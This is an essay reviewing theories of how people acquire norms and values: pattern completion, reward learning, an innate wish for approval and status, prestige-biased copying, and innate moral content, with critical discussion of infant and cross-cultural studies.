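Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if a community has an agreed wording for it, as with laws and proverbs, and implicit if people agree on which cases break it but have no such wording. One study they cite found that Japanese people sat farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans, with Americans in between, yet most people would struggle to state the correct distance. The two kinds of norm can conflict. On a road with a limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers may treat 75 as the proper speed, and the same driver may obey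 the sign one day and keep up with traffic the next.

According to the theory, the brain also stores the two kinds of norm in different places. A new explicit norm is a memory that affects behaviour only when recalled, like the rules of an unfamiliar card game. After enough repetition, the norm becomes part of the network and affects behaviour without being recalled. Having to remember a string of digits should therefore interfere with playing the card game but not with whispering in a cinema. People with damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories, should keep their old manners but be unable to retain a new rule.

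Leibo and colleagues use the distinction between implicit and explicit norms to explain what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Haidt's participants condemned acts such as eating one's dead pet dog and failed to find a reason that survived questioning, but did not change their minds. According to Leibo and colleagues, the participants had an implicit norm against the act and an explicit one that permits whatever is harmless and fair, and people usually follow the implicit norm when there is no chance of a sanction. This explanation fits Haidt's results, but an innate feeling of disgust would also explain them.

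Consolidation, the process by which a norm becomes part of the network, suggests a new test of internalisation, which is whether someone would still follow the norm after losing every memory of learning it. However, people could pass this test without valuing the norm. For example, they keep the usual distance in conversation without thinking it good in itself. A vegetarian who no longer notices that meat is on sale may care deeply about animals, or may just have stopped thinking of meat as food. To tell which, one would have to find out what she would give up to avoid eating meat, which requires some way of comparing how much different things matter to her.

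### Whether reward is needed to explain norms

Millidge agrees with Leibo and colleagues that culture supplies people's concepts and that people learn them by prediction, but they disagree about what makes someone act on a concept. Millidge thinks the woman in the cinema whispers partly because her brain has attached a bad feeling to being inconsiderate. Leibo and colleagues think that having learned what people like her do is enough to make her whisper.

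Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but they argue that a pattern-completing network can produce the same effects. If someone tells the network that the goal of a game is to score as many points as possible, describes the current position, and asks what the player does next, a sufficiently powerful network will name the best move. In this way it can imitate any agent that maximises reward. Their theory and the reward theory can therefore both fit all the facts, and they prefer theirs because it is simpler. Both theories need a network that contains common sense, but only the reward theory also needs someone to specify a reward function.

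The simplification may be smaller than it looks. In the game example, someone still had to write down the goal, as a sentence instead of an equation. Leibo and colleagues also assume that their network makes choices reflecting "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". A network that learned from people's writing could well have such preferences, but it would have copied them from people, and why people have them would still need explaining.

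Leibo and colleagues' main answer is that people work out their preferences from their own past. Someone who remembers many occasions of happily listening to Mongolian folk music, and few of enjoying electronic dance music, concludes that she is the kind of person who likes folk music, and chooses accordingly. This explains how exposure can shape taste, which is hard to explain with a theory that assumes fixed preferences. But Rigoli and Lennon's framework also allows preferences to change, while keeping reward. The example also relies on her having been happy when she listened. If she had heard the same music just as often and been bored, she would have concluded the opposite, so her conclusion depends on something besides exposure, and reward is an obvious candidate.

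Some evidence counts against the idea that people follow norms by working out which actions benefit them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites research on bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows. The expert makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". They had learned what a bow maker does without fully understanding why it works. This is a problem for the view that people calculate consequences, but a smaller one for the view that reward shapes habits, since habits don't require that understanding either. The study also concerns a means, how to make a bow, rather than what people value as an end.

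Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested whether people need an outside incentive to follow rules. In online experiments with 14,034 participants, they explained obedience by four factors: respect for rules, outside incentives, expectations about others, and concern for others. In the baseline experiments, 55–70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule even though it was costly. Molleman said in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) that people "do not merely respond to rewards and punishments". But someone could find obeying a rule rewarding in itself, so the result does not show that reward is unnecessary. Pattern completion also has to explain the 30–45% who broke the rule. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a culture have nearly the same network, so the difference would have to come from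 participants' memories or what kind of people they thought they were. If researchers could use these differences to predict who would obey, that would support the theory.

If either theory can explain any result in its own terms after the fact, a fair test requires both sides to make their predictions beforehand. Suppose people learn that a lottery sets the fine for breaking a rule, so the amount doesn't show how strongly others disapprove. If sanctions work only by informing people about what is acceptable, the amount should make no difference, whereas a reward theory predicts that people will obey more when the fine is larger. If they did, a defender of pattern completion could reply that people have also learned a pattern of avoiding big losses. Researchers would therefore have to train the network, fix the reward function and record both sets of predictions before the experiment. The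 theory that better predicted behaviour in situations it had not been fitted to would then have the stronger case.

Another test would involve dopamine, which reward theories interpret as a signal that things have gone better or worse than expected. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not immediately suggest a role for it. Suppose a drug weakened the dopamine signal without affecting people's memory or their ability to predict what others will say and do. If people still learned new norms as fast as before, that would favour pattern completion. If they still knew what others approved of but did not come to care about it, that would favour Millidge's separation of concepts from the feelings attached to them.

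### Where the first values come from

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* starts with adults who already have a culture, and acknowledges that it says less about how children acquire one. This is a reasonable starting point for modelling how adults behave among strangers, but it is less suited to explaining how people come to have values, because it leaves out childhood, when they probably acquire most of them.

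The gap is hard to fill from within the theory. Leibo and colleagues expect newcomers to learn norms by watching whom others sanction, but assume the newcomers already know which actions are sanctions. They also think people learn from their culture whether a sanction expresses approval or disapproval. A visitor to an unfamiliar cinema knows what shushing means because he grew up among people who shush. A baby lacks that experience, so a frown is at first only a movement of the face to her. She could learn by prediction that frowns tend to come before a raised voice or the loss of a toy. But unless she already minds the raised voice or wants the toy, that knowledge gives her no reason to avoid the frown.

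Children become sensitive to norms early. Two- and three-year-olds object when others break them, and by six some will give up something of their own to punish selfishness. Prediction could explain how they know the norms so young. Millidge can appeal to innate drives to explain why they care. People seem to share some of these drives, such as affection and anger, with other mammals. Leibo and colleagues leave open what children are born with.

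## The view that culture gives content to an innate wish for approval and status

Steven Byrnes thinks that people are born with a love of approval and a dislike of disapproval. A baby born with this dislike would have a reason to avoid frowns as soon as she learned what they meant. Byrnes thinks that people then learn from their culture what wins approval, which may be courage in battle in one place and piety in another.

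The best argument for this view is that people almost everywhere pursue admiration, but for very different things, such as being a good hunter, a rich merchant or a famous scholar. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, an online essay, adds that some people plan for decades to succeed in careers that none of their distant ancestors could have had. Natural selection cannot have given anyone a specific desire to be a much-cited scientist, but it could have given everyone a desire for admiration. People would then learn from their neighbours what earns it, much as people everywhere get hungry but learn from others what counts as food.

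Someone can have this desire without any concept of status. One participant in the discussion imagines Bob, who at lunch wants to sit with the popular children and at dinner dreams of being a film star. To have the desire, Bob only needs a brain that finds both prospects attractive, and he may never notice that they have anything in common.

Another participant replies that status is useful for almost any purpose, so people would learn to seek it even if they were born wanting only food, safety and mates. Approval could also become rewarding through the conditioning that Rigoli and Lennon describe, since a baby's parents smile while they feed and comfort her. People everywhere seek status, which fits all three explanations. If babies care about approval before they could have learned what it brings, that would favour an innate drive.

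### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes calls the proposed drive Approval Reward and describes it as strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose Adam is talking to Zoe. If she seems to feel good, his brain produces a reward, and if she seems to feel bad, it produces a punishment. The effect is larger if he sees her as a friend and as someone important, so Byrnes calls the people whose approval matters most "friends and idols". He gives the example of 13-year-olds, who copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

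Adam also gets some reward from just imagining Zoe's reaction. This reward is much weaker than what he gets from her actual reaction, but it is always available, and Byrnes would not be surprised if some people imagined such reactions 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

Byrnes derives several motives from this one reward. Adam wants credit for making Zoe's life better, so he helps her. He also wants to avoid blame, so he may hide a mistake or tell her only what she wants to hear. He seeks status because it feels good when people are generally pleased to see him. He follows his friends' norms because he comes to want whatever they admire, such as being honest or wearing baggy jeans. When he follows these norms alone and imagines his friends watching, he feels pride. Byrnes thinks pride is also usually what keeps someone saving for a car, because they feel it months before they get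 the car.

In the earlier calculation, the child's estimate V of how rewarding sharing is fell towards 0 after her parents stopped praising her for it, unless sharing had become an end. Suppose instead that imagining her mother's pleasure is worth 0.2, compared with 1 for real praise. Over the next three times she shares without praise, V falls from 0.875 to 0.54, 0.37 and 0.28, and it eventually levels off at 0.2. She seems to have internalised the norm, because she still finds sharing somewhat rewarding when nobody is watching, but her reward function has not changed, since she is still rewarded by approval.

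A version of the devaluation test could distinguish sharing for imagined approval from sharing as an acquired end. Suppose the child learned that her mother and everyone else she admired had come to think sharing was foolish. She should lose interest if she had been sharing for imagined approval, but still want to share if it had become an end. Even if she had been sharing for approval, her interest might not disappear at once. Byrnes compares someone who knows that nobody will discover their misdeed to someone who sits on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and stays anxious despite knowing that it can't get out.

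The biology is speculative. Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old regions deep in the brain, but nobody has found this circuit. He bases part of his proposal on hunger, in which one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, another is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. He guesses that two similar groups determine whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy. He also accepts that several circuits could produce the behaviour he explains with one, so the psychological claims could be right even if he is wrong about the brain.

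### The desires people endorse

People often have desires they would rather not have. Someone may crave sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they enjoyed it. Byrnes claims that the desires people endorse as their own are mostly the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds.

Byrnes argues that wanting something makes a person more likely to get it, so someone who cared only about results would be glad to have all his desires. But Byrnes thinks that when a man thinks of himself as a person who craves sweets, he tends to picture himself from the outside, which brings to mind how others would react. The craving then feels embarrassing, even though the sweets still seem delicious. His reward function responds to these thoughts even though his friends can't see them.

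Suppose a woman enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and think reading is dull, she will tend to see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, she would probably see them the other way round. Byrnes expects her friends' views to affect what she does as well as what she says, because people use willpower to serve the desires they endorse. He also uses the idea to explain why people don't usually mind their goals changing as they get older. Someone who wanted only to cure cancer would try to keep wanting it until cancer was cured, but someone whose friends admire open-mindedness may be happy to change her mind.

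Friends often share values, but this could be because people choose friends who already agree with them. Byrnes himself expects someone whose friends disapprove of her interests to drift away from those friends and find new ones. Randomly assigned university roommates would provide a better test, because if their values later converged, it couldn't be because they had chosen each other.

The claim is also hard to refute, because an idol can be a historical figure or a film character. If all her friends condemn a dissenter, she may still be imagining the approval of a dead saint. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to ask people whom they admire before asking which of their desires they endorse. Byrnes allows for exceptions, but without a rule for predicting them, he could count any case that contradicts the theory as one.

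### How punishment gets started

Approval Reward explains more easily why people follow norms than why they enforce them. One reader of Byrnes's proposal pointed out that being honest wins approval if people like honesty, but punishing liars wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. They will do so only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. Approval could therefore keep enforcement going but not start it, since nobody would expect approval for punishing if nobody had ever punished anyone. Sympathy for victims might lead people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

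Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. In the first step, which doesn't involve norms or approval, everyone learns from seeing many quarrels that people who are angry with someone usually dislike what that person is doing. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes a disappointing dinner more likely for Alice, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy, gets angry and wants to punish her.

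In the second step, people use this knowledge to win approval. Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry with Ella for wearing skinny jeans, Doris will conclude that Carol strongly favours baggy ones. Carol expects this and finds the thought of Doris's approval rewarding, so she has a motive to punish Ella even though Ella's jeans do Carol no harm.

This removes the circularity, because the first punishments come from ordinary conflicts of interest. But the whole explanation depends on how the brain comes to treat a sister as an enemy, which Byrnes says he has not worked out in detail. The explanation also implies, though Byrnes does not mention it, that Carol could misjudge what Doris likes and punish Ella for breaking a norm that neither Carol nor Doris cares about. Ella would then conclude that both of them support it. Norms that few people privately believe in, such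 as the Saudi norm against women working, might survive partly this way.

### Prestige and dominance

If approval is innately rewarding, an influential theory of prestige may partly explain why it evolved to be. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argued that once humans could copy complicated skills accurately, people benefited from copying the most skilled. A novice who wants to learn from a good hunter needs to spend time near him, so she offers help, gifts or praise in return, which Henrich and Gil-White call freely conferred deference. This deference also helps newcomers find someone worth copying, because they can see whom others respect without having to judge everyone's hunting for themselves.

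People can also gain rank through dominance, by threatening to harm others, who give way out of fear. Prestigious people have something to offer, and others defer to them out of admiration. Other primates also have dominance hierarchies, but Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was probably unique to humans. However, in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (2010), Horner, Proctor and colleagues found that chimpanzees preferred to copy the foraging method of an older, higher-ranking animal when another animal used an equally difficult one. The preferred animal also had a record of success, so the others might have been responding to its age, rank or skill.

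The theory explains why people admire others, but the view that they have an innate wish for status also requires that they want to be admired. Natural selection could favour this desire if prestige brought benefits. Research cited in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) found that prestigious men among the Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, had more allies and more children. This correlation does not show that the men wanted prestige for its own sake, because they could have sought it just to gain allies.

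In their review of the evidence, *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) also point out a problem with the idea that people defer to experts in exchange for teaching. If many people defer to the same expert, each has little chance of getting a lesson. A novice might learn more from a less famous hunter who has time to teach her.

### Whether people copy the admired

Experiments on prestige mostly test whether people copy those who get the most attention. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 children, aged about four, a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of them for ten seconds. Each adult then appeared alone and showed her preferences, for example by drinking happily from a cup of blue water and making a disgusted face at a cup of yellow water. The odds that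 a child would copy an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58), so the true effect could be small or very large.

In a second study, Chudek and colleagues found that the effect depended on what the adult was doing when bystanders watched her. If she was using an object, children copied her use of objects but not her taste in food. If she was expressing tastes in food, the reverse was true. Children may therefore have taken the attention as a sign that she knew about that subject, rather than admiring her in general. Copying her choice of drink also does not show that the children acquired a new end, because the disgusted face she made at the other drink suggested that it tasted bad.

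Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) reported the first experiment with adults in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*. They recruited 113 students to design virtual arrowheads and earn points by hunting with them. The students could see how long other players had supposedly spent looking at each design, and tended to copy the designs with the longest viewing times. A random-number generator had produced these times, so they contained no information about quality. Even when the students could also see hunting scores, they relied on the viewing times just as much, although the theory predicts that people should prefer direct evidence of success when they have it.

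Later experiments fit this prediction better. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let 269 adults copy one another's answers in a quiz. Participants who chose to see how often others had been copied picked the most-copied person 97.6% of the time. When they could see quiz scores instead, they preferred those. But when offered prestige information without scores, people copied on only 13.5% of questions, and their score of 69.7% was not reliably higher than the control group's 66.9%.

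Morgan and colleagues tested how people weigh prestige against accuracy as direct information about accuracy improves. They put 800 adults into 80 groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a picture contained more blue or more yellow dots. Participants answered alone for ten rounds, then chose someone to copy in each of forty more. They could see how often each person had been copied, which indicated prestige, and how accurate each had been in the last one, three, five or ten rounds. They gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy when they saw accuracy for only one round, and 0.40 times as much when they saw it for ten. People relied on prestige most when direct information was poor, but that was also when prestige was least clearly related to skill, because a group cannot produce very reliable reputations when none of its members has much evidence.

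Participants also responded disproportionately to differences in prestige. In a simulation that Morgan and colleagues built, the weight someone gives to copying person j is

w = (1 + P)^s × e^(−dD)

where P is j's prestige, which rises each time someone copies j and decays over time, D is the distance to j, d is how much distance matters, and s is sensitivity to prestige. The experiment put s at 2.76. If two people are equally far away and have prestige of 9 and 4, the first gets (10/5)^2.76, or about 6.8 times, the weight of the second. The simulated agents were copying beliefs that made no difference to their survival. If distance did not matter, they all ended up following one individual whenever s was at least 1.5. An arbitrary value could spread through a community in the same way, because the person everyone copies happens to hold it.

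Outside such experiments, the evidence is less consistent, and Jiménez and Mesoudi concluded that support for prestige bias was mixed. In one experiment they review, children aged two to seven were no more likely to copy pointless steps from an adult bystanders had watched than from one the bystanders had ignored. In another, adults liked quotations equally well whether the researchers attributed them to famous people or to invented ones. Descriptions of small-scale societies also contain little sign that people copy prestigious people more than others, though earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) suggests that the bias in animals and in children up to about five may come from old, general-purpose processes rather than a mechanism that evolved for learning from prestigious people.

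These experiments also leave much of the innate wish for status untested. Atkisson and colleagues distinguished paying attention to prestige from wanting it, and tested only attention. Someone could copy an expert's arrowhead purely to score points, without wanting admiration.

### How competition changes what people admire

If people want to stand out, a value can become less useful to its first adopters as it spreads. Suppose that owning paintings brings admiration worth 10 × (1 − x), where x is the share of people who own them, and costs 2. Buying paintings is worthwhile until 80% of people own them, when the net benefit falls to 10 × 0.2 − 2 = 0. Something new that costs 5 would then bring its first owner a net benefit of 10 − 5 = 5, so people who want to stand out have a reason to switch.

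People who seek status through something new will gain none unless others admire it. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that a multicoloured Mohawk may earn respect among punks, while a suit may not. Rivals therefore compete over what deserves admiration as well as over who has the most of it. If Byrnes is right, people who grow up with a new standard will imagine an audience that shares it, and will feel proud when they meet the standard.

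Studies of art preferences give some evidence for this view. In research by Jan Verpooten and Siegfried Dewitte, laypeople preferred portraits of very attractive faces, and it made little difference whether they thought the pictures came from a famous museum. Art experts liked pictures more when they thought the museum owned them, and preferred moderately attractive faces to very attractive ones. Verpooten also found that people generally preferred artworks showing living things to ones showing objects, but the most expert viewers preferred the objects.

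Verpooten and Dewitte suggest that experts' tastes may have diverged from ordinary ones through a runaway process, like the one some theories propose for the peacock's tail. In those theories, peahens that prefer long tails tend to have sons with long tails and daughters who share the preference, so tails get longer as the preference gets stronger. In art, experts' admiration could give certain artists prestige, and novices who admire those artists could adopt and exaggerate the experts' taste. But comparing experts with laypeople does not show that competition caused the difference. People with unusual tastes may be more likely to become experts, or training may help experts see qualities that others miss.

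The qualities people admire can also change because their circumstances change. In one Tsimane village, people still respected good hunters, but influence in settling community disputes now came from schooling and fluent Spanish rather than hunting skill. The researchers thought the respect for hunters might be left over from a time when hunting mattered more. Ambitious young men there have a reason to study Spanish, though they could do so without valuing it for itself.

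The wish for approval can explain both conformity and rebellion. A teenager may dress like her friends to please them, or differently to impress someone else. Predicting which she will do requires knowing whose approval she wants and what she thinks they admire. Culture determines much of that, so an innate wish for approval is by itself a poor guide to which values people will have.

### Morality as a status game

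Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, goes further and claims that "morality/values is in large part a status game". Dai adds that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. Someone who condemns greed to look virtuous, for example, would look less virtuous if they admitted that motive. If Dai is right, people could argue sincerely about what is good and still mostly accept the arguments that are prestigious to accept.

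The second claim makes the first harder to test. If people who talk about status support the theory, and people who don't are hiding their motives or deceiving themselves about them, nothing anyone says could count against it. Their behaviour may not help much either. A critic in the online discussion of status points out that if a man spends the evening with friends, one can say he is improving his standing among them, and if he works late, that he wants a promotion. Another participant replies that the theory still rules out the many things he could do that would leave his status unchanged or lower it. This is a prediction, but a weak one, because people have other reasons to want friends and money.

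Status may also be too broad a category. Another critic divides it into friendship, caring and trust, which tend to go together but are different motives. If Adam brings Zoe good news, Byrnes thinks Adam's reward comes from Zoe's happiness, and any increase in her admiration for him is incidental. Byrnes also proposes a separate sympathy drive, which makes other people's happiness rewarding and their suffering unpleasant. A nurse who comforts a dying stranger may want respect, but she may also want him to suffer less.

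Experiments that make people anonymous cannot by themselves settle how much of morality is about status, because people may still imagine an audience. A better experiment would change what participants think that audience admires. Researchers could tell some participants that people they look up to consider a certain kind of charity naive, then let everyone donate in secret. If the participants who were told this gave much less, even though the charity did just as much good, that would support Dai's view, unless they took the criticism as evidence that the charity didn't work.

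## Three views of what is inherited: moral content, a capacity for norms, or neither

Researchers disagree about whether children inherit more than a wish for approval. Mikhail and Haidt think children inherit some moral content, such as a readiness to condemn hitting or admire loyalty. Sripada and Stich think children inherit mechanisms for learning norms, while Heyes thinks children learn both norms and how to think about them from other people.

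These researchers call a trait innate if genes give children a specific propensity to develop it, even if it is absent at birth or later changed by experience. Haidt compares the innate part of morality to a first draft that each culture edits.

### Innate moral content

Mikhail's case rests on judgements that people make easily but cannot explain. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but may not push a heavy man onto the line to stop it. Either act would kill one person and save five. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously classify the push as battery (intentionally striking someone without their permission) and the death on the side track as a side effect. Parents don't teach this distinction and most adults can't state it, so he thinks children inherit part of it.

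This is a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the kind Noam Chomsky made famous for grammar. If a child knows more than her experience could have taught her, she must have got the rest from her genes. The argument fails if her experience was richer than it looks. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites work by Shaun Nichols and colleagues showing that ordinary statistical learning could explain people's related habit of assuming that a rule forbids doing something but not letting it happen.

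Suppose a child thinks that a rule forbids either 10 ways of causing harm, or those 10 plus 10 ways of letting harm happen. She hears about four breaches, all of which involve causing harm. If they are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each had a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one, so together they favour the narrow rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. She can reach this conclusion without being told that letting harm happen is allowed. Nichols's learners still start with the concepts of agent, intention and cause, so he has replaced innate moral content with more general innate concepts.

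Haidt's moral foundations theory claims more than Mikhail's. *Separate and unequal* lists six domains in the current version: care, equality, proportionality (giving people what their contributions deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt thinks that evolution prepared people to care about such things, and that each society develops some of them more than others. A society with hardly any rules about purity is therefore consistent with the theory, so surveys of cultural variation are unlikely to refute it, and evidence from babies could be a better test.

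### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes. The shape repeatedly tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either character, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper because it appeared just before something fun. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in this version did not point uphill, so infants could not tell what it was trying to do. In *Friend or Foe?*, Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014) avoided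 part of the problem by having two people make the same movements. One comforted a person and harmed an object, while the other did the reverse. Infants aged 10 months and toddlers aged 29 months preferred the one who comforted the person.

Other results were harder to reproduce. In a 2011 puppet show, 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another open a box. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat this, in which 62.5% and 50% chose the helper. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

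*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reported the largest test, which used the hill scenario again. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and kept the data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw characters help or hinder another, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw characters push a lifeless object in the same ways, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. A small preference could still exist, but one as large as that found in 2007, when 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, would have been obvious.

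In the same year, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reported a positive result from much younger babies. Five-day-olds watched two videos side by side for up to two minutes. In both, a ball tried to climb a slope and fell back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one video and to the bottom in the other. Newborns looked at the helping video for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering video for 30.1. In a repeat, the averages were 45.2 and 28.2. In another experiment, with balls that approached or avoided each other, newborns looked longer at the approach. Each of the three groups had 18 babies, 14 of whom looked longer at the friendlier event.

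Five-day-olds have had almost no chance to learn what helping is, so the result would be strong evidence of something innate if it holds up. But the control condition, in which the first ball was lifeless and there was nobody to help, raises a doubt. Newborns showed no reliable preference overall, but in the first of two trials they looked longer at the downward push (22.8 seconds against 12.9). Unless this was chance, something other than help or harm affected where they looked. Geraci and colleagues could not repeat the control because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns. They also accept that babies may just like to watch things that move in line with one another, a preference that is social but may not be moral.

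It would be strange for a preference to exist at five days and vanish by eight months. Perhaps looking is a more sensitive measure than reaching. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants also looked more at helpers, but they did not reliably evaluate characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. Hamlin, who also worked on the newborn study, has had trouble repeating classic findings in her own laboratory but not online, according to the notes for *Episode 32*, an interview on the podcast It's Innate.

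Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, they might not be judging them to be good. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested what infants of 14 and 15 months expect a helper to do next. In experiments with 52 infants each, the infants first saw one character help a climber and another hinder it. They then looked longer, which researchers take as a sign of surprise, when the former hinderer helped the same climber past a wall (20.9 seconds) than when the former helper did (17.2 seconds). When a new character needed help, they looked about equally long whichever one helped (19.4 and 19.6 seconds). The infants seem to have concluded that the helper cared about that climber, not that it was kind in general.

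The conclusions of these experiments also depend heavily on how researchers interpret looking time. Pepe and colleagues took longer looking as a sign of surprise, whereas Geraci and colleagues took it as a sign of preference. Both interpretations are standard for their kind of experiment, but newborns who looked longer at helping because it was the odder of the two events would have produced the same data. The infant studies are now weak support for innate moral content, and the newborn result needs a much larger replication before anyone relies on it.

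### Cooperative morals in 60 societies

If some values are innate, they should appear in almost every society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for seven candidates in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent the regions of the world. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation identified in game theory. For example, people have a reason to help relatives because they share genes with them, and they can avoid fights over something by recognising the claim of whoever had it first.

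Coders read 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. This produced 962 observations, of which 961 were positive.

| Behaviour | Societies where sources call it good (of 60) | Positive observations |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
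| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 17 |

The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the people he stole from. Curry and colleagues reply that one cooperative value had overridden another, and that seven other passages show the Chuuk respecting property. The reply is reasonable here, but a theory that lets any of seven values override any other will seldom meet a clear counterexample.

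A missing entry in the table usually means that no anthropologist mentioned the subject, and societies with more written about them tended to show more of the seven values. Only nine societies have an entry for fairness. If those nine were a random sample, about 28% of all societies could think fair division bad and there would still be a 5% chance of finding no exceptions among the nine (0.72⁹ is about 0.05). For property, which has entries for 54 societies, the same calculation gives a limit of about 5% of societies.

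The coding rules also made positive results easier to get. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as approval, although the phrase might be the anthropologist's own. Respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who honoured cattle raids on their neighbours would still have counted as valuing it. But the coders never disagreed about whether a passage was positive or negative, and it is hard to believe that wording alone produced a ratio of 961 to 1. The survey is good evidence against the claim that every value one society praises is condemned by another.

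It is much weaker evidence that people are born with these values. Every society that boils its food uses pots that hold water, and this needs no genetic explanation. People everywhere have relatives, possessions and enemies, and groups that did not honour help or courage may have broken up or copied groups that did. Curry and colleagues themselves describe morality as a mixture of "instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions". Bloom, in a comment published with the study, objected that they do not say which parts are innate and which are learned. He also pointed out that people moralise many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as masturbation and the treatment of corpses. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

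The seven values are also very general. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held them, but had the impression that societies ranked them differently. Some seemed to put family above the group, while others put the group first. Some seemed to demand revenge, while others gave it up to keep the peace. A child therefore has a lot to learn even if she is born approving of all seven.

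### Innate machinery for learning norms

Sripada and Stich's model, published in 2006, is about how she learns it. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which people follow as an end and whose breach tends to provoke anger or blame. Suppose a four-year-old goes to a funeral, where a boy laughs and several adults glare at him. In the model, two mechanisms deal with this, one for acquiring norms and one for carrying them out:

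1. The acquisition mechanism notices the glares as a sign that a norm applies here.
2. It infers what the norm is, perhaps that nobody should laugh at funerals.
3. It passes the rule to the execution mechanism, which keeps it in a store with all the others she has learned.
4. At the next funeral, the stored rule makes her want to keep quiet, even if nobody would notice her laughing.
5. If her cousin laughs, the mechanism detects the breach and triggers emotions such as anger or contempt, which make her want to punish him.

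Conscious reasoning is a partly separate system in the model. A person can work out what her rules imply and argue about them, but she doesn't need to reason to acquire a rule or feel motivated to follow it. Sripada and Stich also suggest that innate biases affect which rules she acquires. She may pick up a rule more readily if it concerns something disgusting, or if admired people follow it.

Sripada and Stich think both mechanisms are innate and specialised for norms, for four reasons. Every known society has norms. Norms govern important matters such as food, sex and rank. Children become sensitive to norms early, without being taught. And people seem to treat following norms as an end in itself. They wrote that all this was hard to explain without innate mechanisms.

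Chudek and Henrich proposed in 2011 that such mechanisms could have evolved in response to culture. In their account, once people could copy one another accurately, groups came to share standards of behaviour, and anyone who broke them risked losing allies, mates or even their life. The standards varied between groups and could change within a lifetime, so genes could not adapt to any particular one. But a child born into any group would face some standards and be punished for breaking them. Natural selection therefore favoured children who assumed that behaviour had rules, learned them quickly and disliked breaking them.

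Groups also competed, and those whose norms made members cooperate tended to win. People who readily adopted cooperative norms therefore did better, which made it easier for groups to maintain demanding norms. Biologists call this kind of feedback loop gene–culture coevolution. In another example, dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, and those genes made dairy farming more worthwhile.

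### How children share, and what they protest at

Bailey House and colleagues tested part of this account in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020), a study of eight societies that ranged from city dwellers to foragers. Adults and children chose between sharing a reward equally with someone else and keeping all of it. How often adults shared varied between societies, and the judgments of other members of their society about what was right predicted their choices.

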